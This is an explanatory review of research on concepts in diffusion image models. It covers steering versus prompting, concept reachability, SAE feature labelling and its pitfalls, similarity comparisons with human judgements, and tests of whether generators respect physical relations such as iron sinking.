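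Here $h_{\text{blue}}$ and $h_{\text{large}}$ are the components of $h$ along the network's vectors for a strong blue and a large object. The intervention increases $h_{\text{blue}}$ and reduces $h_{\text{large}}$.

Ordinary inputs began to work after about 8,000 training steps in some of the five runs and never worked in the others. Both alternatives worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, and none of the three methods worked before then. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns to combine the concepts at about 6,000 steps, and that further training, when it succeeds, connects the ordinary input to that ability.

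To test the second part of this explanation, they took the module that converts the input into $h$ from the final model and put it into copies saved earlier in training. In some runs, this let the copies draw small blue circles from about the point in training when the interventions started to work. It failed in other runs, so an ability and its connection to the input aren't always neatly separate.

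The alternatives also had more chances to succeed than the ordinary input. The overprompting score is the best of five colour settings, and the researchers tried 16 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Trying more settings could make an ability seem to appear somewhat earlier, but it can't explain why all those settings failed before the turn, or why some runs never responded to the ordinary input.

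Missing words in the training prompts produced a similar gap. Park and colleagues trained a model on red triangles but hid the word "red" in half of those prompts, then asked it for a blue triangle. Overprompting reached 100 percent accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps. When they hid "red" in all of those prompts, the model drew red triangles when prompted with "blue triangle".

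### Rare, uncaptioned and tied concepts

Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, examined which faults in the training data prevent a model from producing a concept. They define the *reachability* of a combination of concepts, for a given method, as the proportion of images generated with that method that contain the combination. A combination can therefore be reachable by steering but not by prompting.

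The pictures show one coloured shape partly covering another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". Three shapes and three colours give 54 combinations, since the two shapes never share a colour, and the balanced data set has 1,000 pictures of each. To steer the model toward a target combination, the researchers used an optimizer to find a vector that helped the frozen denoiser predict the noise in pictures of that combination. They added this vector to the text embedding or, in other tests, to the activations at the bottleneck. The results are averages over four models with different random seeds.

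| Training data | Prompting | Steering the text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | above 90% | above 90% |
| No square ever in front | fails | above 50% |
| Back shape blue only when it is a circle | fails to separate the two | moderately high |
| Captions mention fewer than two of the four properties | below 30% | below 30% |

Removing pictures with a red shape at the back, or a square in front, reduced success only slowly until the concept appeared in about 1 percent of the data. Below that, success dropped sharply. Steering the bottleneck was less reliable than steering the text embedding, and it got worse as more properties had to change, even with balanced data.

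Results for tied concepts show that a model can partly separate two properties that always occurred together in training. In the training data, a blue shape at the back was always a circle, and a circle at the back was always blue. Steering could still produce either property without the other. Adding some blue shapes of other kinds to the training data made blue non-circles easier to produce, and non-blue circles somewhat easier too.

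The models did worst when the captions left out a property. If the captions never mentioned the colour of the back shape, the models drew the other properties correctly but got that colour right little more often than chance. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found the same in a model of celebrity faces. When the captions omitted either gender or hats, about 50 percent of the images matched the target, and when they omitted both, about 25 percent did, which are the rates expected from random choice.

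A model at chance level has still learned the concept. It draws men and women, with and without hats, but the user has no way to choose between them. This lack of control may depend on the method used. Haas and colleagues found directions for smiling and gender in a face model trained without captions, so another way of finding a direction might succeed where an optimized vector fails.

### Revealing a concept or constructing it

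These experiments suggest that a model can hold concepts that prompts don't bring out. But the steering may instead supply the concept, since steering a model into producing something doesn't show that the model had already learned it.

This reading should be taken seriously for the reachability results, because the optimizer adjusted 5,120 numbers in the text embedding using pictures of the very combination the model was supposed to produce. When a model that never saw a square in front draws one, the missing information may have come from the optimized embedding. Powerful decoders raise a similar problem because they can extract nearly anything from the starting noise, and a powerful enough intervention may be able to produce a concept from a network that never had it.

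Some results are evidence against the idea that steering creates the ability from scratch. The same procedure did poorly when captions left properties out, so it can't make a network draw whatever the experimenter wants. At the bottleneck, combinations that needed a longer vector were harder to reach, as expected if steering works best for pictures the model is already close to producing. But this pattern did not appear in the text embedding, where steering worked best.

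Park and colleagues' evidence for a hidden ability is stronger because their intervention was much weaker. They built it from the network's own vectors and adjusted two strengths, without optimizing anything on pictures of small blue circles. As a control, they tried the same interventions on earlier copies of the network, and these failed, so something the network learned later must have contributed to the result.

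A comparable control for optimized steering would need a second model that lacks the concept. A network with random weights would be a start, but too easy a test, since it can't draw any shape. It would be better to train two models on similar pictures, with squares at the back for one and no squares anywhere for the other. The experimenter would then optimize a vector for each model, using the same pictures of squares in front and the same number of steps. If both models then drew squares in front equally often, the vector would be supplying the concept. If only the first did, its training on squares at the back must have mattered, and steering would have extended an existing concept to a new position.

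Researchers could also test whether the vector generalizes by adding one optimized only on pictures of green squares in front to prompts for red and blue shapes. If the squares took on the new colours, the vector would be acting on something like the model's concept of a square, rather than just encoding the pictures used to find it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues report neither control, so their success with unseen combinations shows what a model can produce with help, but not how much of it the model had learned.

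### From toy models to Stable Diffusion

The toy results only partly carry over to photographs. When Park and colleagues trained a model on celebrity faces but left out women with hats, ordinary inputs never produced such images in 2 million training steps, although interventions began to succeed after about 500,000. Okawa and colleagues saw new combinations of gender, smiling and hair colour appear roughly in order of their distance from the training data, with one exception, which they attribute to an imbalance between men and women. But these were small models with a few labelled attributes. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* notes that real concepts are often hierarchical or describe relations between things, which its grid of independent properties leaves out.

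Researchers disagree about whether diffusion models can generate new combinations of learned concepts, even in simple settings. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) argues that standard diffusion models fail to extrapolate to such combinations, and reports much larger errors outside the training distribution than inside it.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tried steering in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three difficult prompts, optimizing each vector on 200 pictures. Steering turned several unrelated images into recognizable beakers. For "a person walking left" it often changed little, and some people ended up facing right, although none of the 200 pictures showed that. For a black-and-white rainbow, some rainbows became grey arcs, some disappeared, and some turned into what looked like wood grain. The researchers judged these examples by eye and gave no success rates.

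The failures fit the toy results fairly well. About 3.5 million captions in the training collection contain "walking", but only 431 contain "walking left", so the captions almost never state the direction. The 1 percent threshold doesn't carry over in the same way. "Beaker" appears in about 52,000 of roughly 2 billion captions (less than 0.003 percent), yet the model sometimes draws a beaker without any steering. The number of examples may matter more than their share of the data, or the model may learn about beakers from pictures of other glassware, but it is hard to find out which in a collection that size.

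## Whether the model's concepts match human ones

Stable Diffusion sometimes draws a recognizable beaker, but its concept of a beaker may still differ from a chemist's. Researchers who say a model's concepts match human ones may be making any of three claims. The recovery claim is that a readout can find a human concept, such as depth, in the model's activations. The naming claim is that a unit found without labels, such as an SAE feature, corresponds to something people have a word for. The organisation claim is that the model relates concepts to one another as people do, for example by treating dogs as more like cats than like cars.

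Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, smiling was easy to recover from sixteen of He and colleagues' SAE features together, but no single feature tracked it well enough to be labeled "smiling".

### A feature that responds to most dogs

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that seems to represent dogs and checks it on 10,000 pictures.

| Pictures | Number | Feature active | Among the 64 strongest |
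|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 500 | 450 | 64 |
| Other furry four-legged animals | 300 | 240 | 0 |
| Everything else | 9,200 | 184 | 0 |

Only 51 percent of the 874 pictures that activate the feature show a dog. The feature is active for 90 percent of the dog pictures and only 4.5 percent of the others, but most pictures don't show dogs, so the 4.5 percent amounts to nearly as many pictures as the 90 percent.

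The false alarms also follow a pattern, as 79 percent of the pictures that activate the feature show furry four-legged animals. A single accuracy figure would not show this pattern, because it depends on how many wolves and foxes the test includes. A test of whether a feature means "dog" needs many pictures of similar animals that are not dogs.

### Comparing similarity judgements

A concept can be easy to recover from activations that are organised very differently from human concepts. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for animals and −1 for everything else, and the second measures brightness.

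| Picture | Activations |
|---|---|
| Dog in snow | (1, 5) |
| Cat at night | (1, −5) |
| White car | (−1, 5) |

A linear probe can read "animal" perfectly from the first activation. But the cosine similarity is 0.92 between the dog and the car and −0.92 between the dog and the cat, so by this measure the cat is the odd one out, while most people would pick the car. Multiplying the first activation by 10 raises the similarity between the dog and the cat to 0.6 and makes the car the odd one out.

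*An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) ran this kind of comparison on three versions of Stable Diffusion. It used the THINGS dataset, in which 12,340 people looked at three photographs at a time and chose the one least like the others. They made 4.7 million choices, covering 1,854 kinds of object.

To get the model's answers, they added noise to each photograph and passed it through the denoiser without a prompt. They averaged each block's activations over all positions, then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of photographs. They took the photograph outside the most similar pair as the model's odd one out.

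People often disagree on this task. If 60 percent choose the car and 40 percent choose the cat, no fixed answer can match more than 60 percent of the responses. Over the whole collection, this disagreement limits the score to about 67 percent, while guessing gives 33 percent. The table shows the best score from any denoiser block and the score from the text encoder's vector for the object's name.

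| Model | Denoiser, best block | Text encoder, object's name |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.3% | 44.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43.3% | 48.5% |
| Stable Diffusion Turbo | 45.5% | 48.5% |

The denoisers' scores are only about a third of the way from chance to the limit. They score about the same as image models trained without labels on ImageNet-1k, a much smaller dataset. In two of the three models, an object's name predicts human judgements better than the denoiser's activations for a photograph of the object. This somewhat supports the view that much of the meaning comes from the text encoder.

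The best block was usually the second in the upsampling half of the U-Net. The narrow middle scored lower, though only slightly in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the h-space results may not carry over because the models in those studies were trained on much less varied images. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, a 2026 study that compares a video generator with human brain activity, also points to intermediate layers. It finds less visual information in the generator's first and last layers.

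The scores changed little until noise reached about 30 percent of the schedule, and then they fell. Adding the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the object's name kept them fairly stable even under heavy noise. But heavy noise hides most of the photograph and leaves the denoiser with little except the prompt, so the stability reflects the text more than what the denoiser recognizes in the photograph.

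### What a low similarity score leaves open

The denoisers may still have the relevant concepts despite their low scores. Linhardt and colleagues also used linear regression to predict 45 dimensions that another model had derived from human judgements. People had given these dimensions names such as "circular" and "string-related". Most were easiest to predict from the block that scored best on the odd-one-out task, but colours were easier to predict from shallower blocks.

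They then fitted a linear transformation of the activations to human answers, much like the rescaling in the dog, cat and car example. This raised the scores substantially, but not to the level of models trained to match images with text. The transformation also makes the result harder to interpret, because part of the organisation comes from the human answers. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that the model that best fits human judgements isn't always the right one. It recommends testing a comparison on answers produced by a known model, to see how often it identifies that model.

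These tests cover only U-Nets and objects, so they don't settle how diffusion transformers organise concepts, or how any of these models organise styles or facial expressions. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) still cited Linhardt and colleagues for the odd-one-out performance of diffusion models.

Their own experiment may help explain the low scores. They trained versions of one network on different mixtures of two goals, classifying images and modelling which images are likely. In each of six comparisons with people, the version that matched best was trained on both goals. Diffusion training resembles training on the second goal alone. However, these networks were energy-based models, which learn in a different way, so the explanation still needs testing on a denoiser.

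### Making the same mistakes as people

Other evidence seemed to show a much closer match. Priyank Jaini and colleagues used Imagen as a classifier and found that it made unusually human-like errors. It also had a strong *shape bias*. Given a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, it usually classified the picture as a cat, as people do.

*Error consistency* measures shared errors, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each classify 80 percent of the pictures correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of pictures. If the actual figure is 78 percent, their error consistency is (0.78 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.31, which is also Imagen's score.

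In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found a simpler explanation for Imagen's human-like errors. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. Shrinking a CLIP model's input in the same way raised its error consistency with humans from 0.28 to 0.35, and blurring the images raised it to 0.37. Blurring also increased the model's shape bias enough to account for Imagen's. CLIP isn't a diffusion model, so human-like errors on these tests are weak evidence that diffusion training produces human-like concepts.

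### How the strongest images flatter a label

Most researchers name a feature from the images that activate it most strongly. In the dog example, the 64 strongest images all show dogs, so a person or a vision-language model would confidently label it "dog". That label doesn't reflect the weaker activations, just over half of which are for something other than dogs.

Searching through many features adds another bias. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features that each respond at random to half of all pictures, and someone looks for one that separates five pictures with dogs from five without. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of classifying all ten correctly, so about ten features will look perfect, even though each would be right only half the time on new pictures. Researchers therefore need to test a label on pictures they didn't use to choose or name the feature, including pictures that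 activate it weakly or not at all.

Xu and colleagues ran one such test on SANA-Sprint. They used human-labelled pictures to select a single SAE feature for nudity, then tested it on 118 pictures from different scenes and prompt templates. The AUROC was 0.980, where 1 is perfect. This result supports the label for that feature, but it doesn't show how accurate a typical label is, because they had searched for a feature that would do well.

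In tests on vision encoders, Gu and colleagues found that the images that activate a feature most strongly were much less useful for predicting its response to new images.

### Labels from other models

A vision-language model can label thousands of features, but its label may describe what a feature's top-activating pictures have in common without identifying what in them activates the feature. If all of those pictures show a dog on grass, "dog", "grass" and "outdoor pet" all fit. Using another vision-language model to grade the label doesn't solve this, especially if the two models make similar mistakes.

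Matching features to words in a joint image-text embedding avoids written descriptions but has a similar weakness. Some feature is always the closest match to "red dress", even if none represents it. Which feature is closest also depends on how the experimenter phrases the search. Xu and colleagues subtracted the plain object from the search, for example "dress" from "red dress". This raised the average steering effect on their scale from 21.8 to 30.6 for SANA-Sprint, but only from 17.9 to 19.9 for Nitro-1-PixArt.

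Automatic judges can also fail on pictures unlike their training data. An existing classifier correctly identified the style of only 9.9 percent of SANA-Sprint's test pictures, so Xu and colleagues trained a new one, which reached 77.5 percent. They used it to check features they had selected for ten artistic styles. Suppressing the matching feature removed the style in 53.8 percent of pictures, compared with 3.5 percent when they suppressed a feature for another style. This is good evidence that the features' names aren't arbitrary, although the figure comes from the best-performing dictionary. Suppression also had a strong effect on some styles, such as mosaics, but little effect on others, such as neon lines.

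### Asking people to name what a model has learned

Human raters don't share a vision-language model's tendencies, but they also disagree with one another. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes SAE features in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, relies on visual inspection because the field has no accepted measure of human interpretability.

The largest rating study here is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which covers 162 vision models, none of them a diffusion model. Mahner, Lam and colleagues reduced each model's similarities between objects to 50 dimensions. For each of 1,059 dimensions, online raters judged whether the 64 highest-scoring images shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither. The typical rater agreed with the majority 67 percent of the time.

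The raters' answers depended heavily on whether other models had a similar dimension. Raters chose "neither" for 78 percent of the dimensions most specific to one model, but for 4 percent of those shared most widely across models. Yet the specific dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity structure as the widely shared ones. A list of clearly named units can therefore leave out much of how a model organises objects.

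The raters saw only the strongest images for each dimension, which may make the dimensions look more coherent than they are. Mahner and colleagues partly checked this by measuring how much of each dimension's variation across all 22,248 photographs depended on the kind of object shown. This proportion also tended to be higher for widely shared dimensions, so the choice of images doesn't fully explain the pattern.

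### Whether a second run finds the same features

If a feature reflects how the denoiser represents something, another SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. But it may not, because different dictionaries of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Suppose a layer represents red, blue, circle and square as four perpendicular directions of length 1, and every picture shows one colour and one shape. One dictionary could have a feature for each colour and each shape, while another could have one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both have four features and reconstruct every activation exactly.

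For a TopK SAE that allows two active features, the loss is the same with either dictionary, so the random starting weights may decide which one it learns. An L1 penalty favours the dictionary of combinations. The penalty is 2 when "red" and "circle" are separate features, but only 1.41 when "red circle" is a single feature, because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides. People find separate colour and shape features more useful, but the loss doesn't favour them.

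Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that the features an ordinary SAE learns can depend heavily on the random seed. The evidence for this comes from DINOv2, an image-analysis model, rather than from a diffusion or language model. To reduce the problem, they used an *archetypal* SAE, whose feature directions must be weighted averages of real activations. This restriction helps different runs find the same features, but it doesn't show that the original model uses those features.

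Mahner and colleagues measured how stable their 50 dimensions for each vision model were across repeated runs. They paired the dimensions from different runs and squared the cosine of each pair, so a perfect match scores 1. The median score for runs on the same model was 0.84. But they used matrix factorization instead of an SAE, and 50 broad dimensions are probably easier to find again than thousands of narrow features. The closest result for diffusion models comes from Chefer and colleagues, who obtained fairly stable word lists from repeated runs. They didn't use an SAE either, so it is still unclear how stable named SAE features in denoisers are.

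### Concepts that generators draw too rarely or too often

A model may respond correctly to a word and still draw the thing more or less often than it appears in the training data. Bohacek and colleagues looked for such differences in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a large web collection, and generated a new picture from each caption with each model. They then used their SAE to express DINOv2's activations for the real and generated pictures as strengths of 32,000 features.

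For each feature $k$, they compared its average strength $\xi_k$ in the two sets:

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\text{average } \xi_k \text{ in generated pictures} - \text{average } \xi_k \text{ in real pictures}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, and equal averages give 0.5. They called a concept suppressed if $\delta$ was below 0.1 and exaggerated if above 0.9. These limits correspond to a difference of about 2.2 in average strength.

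The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. The exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds, and all four generators tended to draw shadows under animals too heavily. Suppression was more common than exaggeration. Some gaps were specific to one model, such as the cooking pans missing from Kandinsky's pictures. The scores for the two Stable Diffusion versions had a correlation of 0.82, but Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated less with those for PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46).

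Rare concepts tended to show larger differences than common ones, so a shortage of training examples probably explains many of the differences. Further training may reduce them, since a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on human preferences produced pictures whose features were closer to those of the real images.

The measure is limited because it uses the difference between averages instead of their ratio. If a feature has an average strength of 1 in real pictures, its $\delta$ can't fall below 0.27, even if the concept never appears in the generated pictures. DINOv2 may also miss some concepts altogether. And because the SAE is applied to finished pictures, not the generators' activations, a suppressed concept may still be present in the denoiser, where steering could bring it out.

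The range of pictures can be too narrow even when each picture fits its prompt. According to *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026), people associate success with athletic training, exams and promotions, while image generators mostly show office work. On a measure of how varied the situations were, people averaged 15.2 and the models 3.5. The examples come from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which may not be a diffusion model. The study also compares situations that people listed with pictures that models drew, and some situations may be easier to list than to draw.

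### Iron that floats

For most people, knowing what iron is includes knowing that a block of it sinks in water. In *LINA*, Yu and Lu (2025) tested whether generators' outputs are consistent with relations like this. In one example, the prompt "a small iron block in a glass full of water" produced a floating block. When they removed the effect of the word "iron" from the prompt's vectors, the block became an ice cube. They take this as a sign that the model had used a familiar layout, ice in a glass, and given the ice the texture of iron.

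In their larger test, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 Krea each made 50 pictures for each of 287 prompts about optics, density and unusual combinations. A vision-language model judged whether each picture contained the things named in the prompt and the things that physics implied, such as a reflection. The named things were correct 94.3 percent of the time and the implied things 80.4 percent of the time. Yu and Lu then neutralized different words in the prompt's vectors.

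| Words neutralized | Named things correct | Implied physics correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 80.4% |
| Relations, such as "on" or "hits" | 91.8% | 5.2% |
| Objects and attributes, such as "red" or "ball" | 3.1% | 92.5% |

They conclude that the denoiser has the necessary knowledge, but that the prompt doesn't guide it strongly enough toward the right relation. The table clearly shows that different words influence appearance and relations, but it is less clear that the measure captures physics. Implied physics scored higher when the objects had nearly disappeared because, Yu and Lu explain, the model still drew, for example, a reflection texture. But a reflection texture without a clear object to reflect isn't evidence that the model relates reflections to objects.

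They also masked part of a finished picture and had the model fill it in. With the prompt, showing the model the object barely improved its drawing of the implied effect, which was correct 81.1 percent of the time. Without the prompt, the success rate was 2.2 percent. A person who saw a ball on a mirror would expect a reflection without a caption. But these models rely heavily on prompts, and they may be bad at filling in any missing part without one. A control with missing parts that involve no physical relation, such as the rest of a brick wall, would test whether the failure is specific to physical relations.

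In a further test, the visible effect contradicted the prompt. For example, the reflection was green but the prompt specified a red ball. The model followed the prompt 94 percent of the time. Yu and Lu treat this as neglect of physical consistency, though an illustrator given the same instructions might also paint the ball red.

These models usually draw the physical effect that a prompt implies, so the evidence does not show that they lack physical knowledge in general. It does suggest that their concept of a material can include how it looks without how it behaves. Xu and colleagues found a similar difference when steering with single features, which changed colours and textures more easily than an object's state or geometry, such as whether an umbrella was open.

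### People don't match each other perfectly either

Someone could object that these tests expect too much, since people who disagree about whether a stool is a chair or whether a face is oval still count as sharing those concepts. On this view, the match between people and models should be a matter of degree, judged against how well people match one another.

The data support this standard. The odd-one-out task has a limit of 67 percent because people give different answers. Chang Ortega and colleagues report that people are only about 83 percent consistent even when judging which of two distorted image patches looks more like an original. Judgements also depend on what else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that a version of DINOv2 predicted 68.7 percent of odd-one-out choices when it took the surrounding images into account, and 59.8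 percent when it didn't. A single fixed table of similarities is therefore an imperfect description of human concepts too.

Stable Diffusion's best scores on the odd-one-out task are still around 45 percent, well below the maximum that disagreement among people allows. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that vision models make more errors on triplets where people are uncertain. This isn't good evidence of human-like uncertainty, because almost any reasonable model would make more errors there, since nobody can reliably predict answers on which people are split.

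A fairer comparison would use the full spread of human answers. Suppose 50 percent of people choose the first picture, 45 percent the second and 5 percent the third. A model that chooses the second doesn't pick the most common answer but is still well within the normal human range, unlike one that chooses the third. Ordinary accuracy scores the second choice at 45 percent and the third at 5 percent on this triplet, but averaging over many triplets hides whether a low score comes from many reasonable minority answers or from some answers that hardly anyone would give.

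### Evidence that is still missing

To test whether names fit features, researchers would need to choose features at random from a denoiser's SAE, rather than those with the clearest images, and record which ones reappear with other seeds. One group of people would name the features. A second group would see only the names and predict which new pictures activate each feature. The pictures would cover the whole range of activation strengths and include near misses. If a feature were named "dog", the second group would also predict which pictures other people had labelled "dog". The name would be fair if they predicted the feature's activations about as well as they predicted those labels. Suppressing the feature should then affect dogs but not wolves.

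To compare how diffusion transformers and people organise concepts, researchers need to repeat the odd-one-out test on these models and report separate results for triplets on which nearly everyone agrees. Any transformation fitted to human answers should be tested on objects that weren't used to fit it. The baseline could be a text encoder given only the objects' names, because a denoiser that did no better would offer little evidence of its own human-like organisation.

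To test whether a model's concept of iron includes the fact that it sinks, researchers could use prompts that differ only in the material, such as a block of iron, wood or ice in the same glass of water, and have people judge the pictures. If the blocks floated or sank correctly across many containers and viewpoints, including unfamiliar ones, the model's concept of iron would include some of its behaviour. If iron floated whenever ice did, the model's concept would match the human one only in how iron looks.
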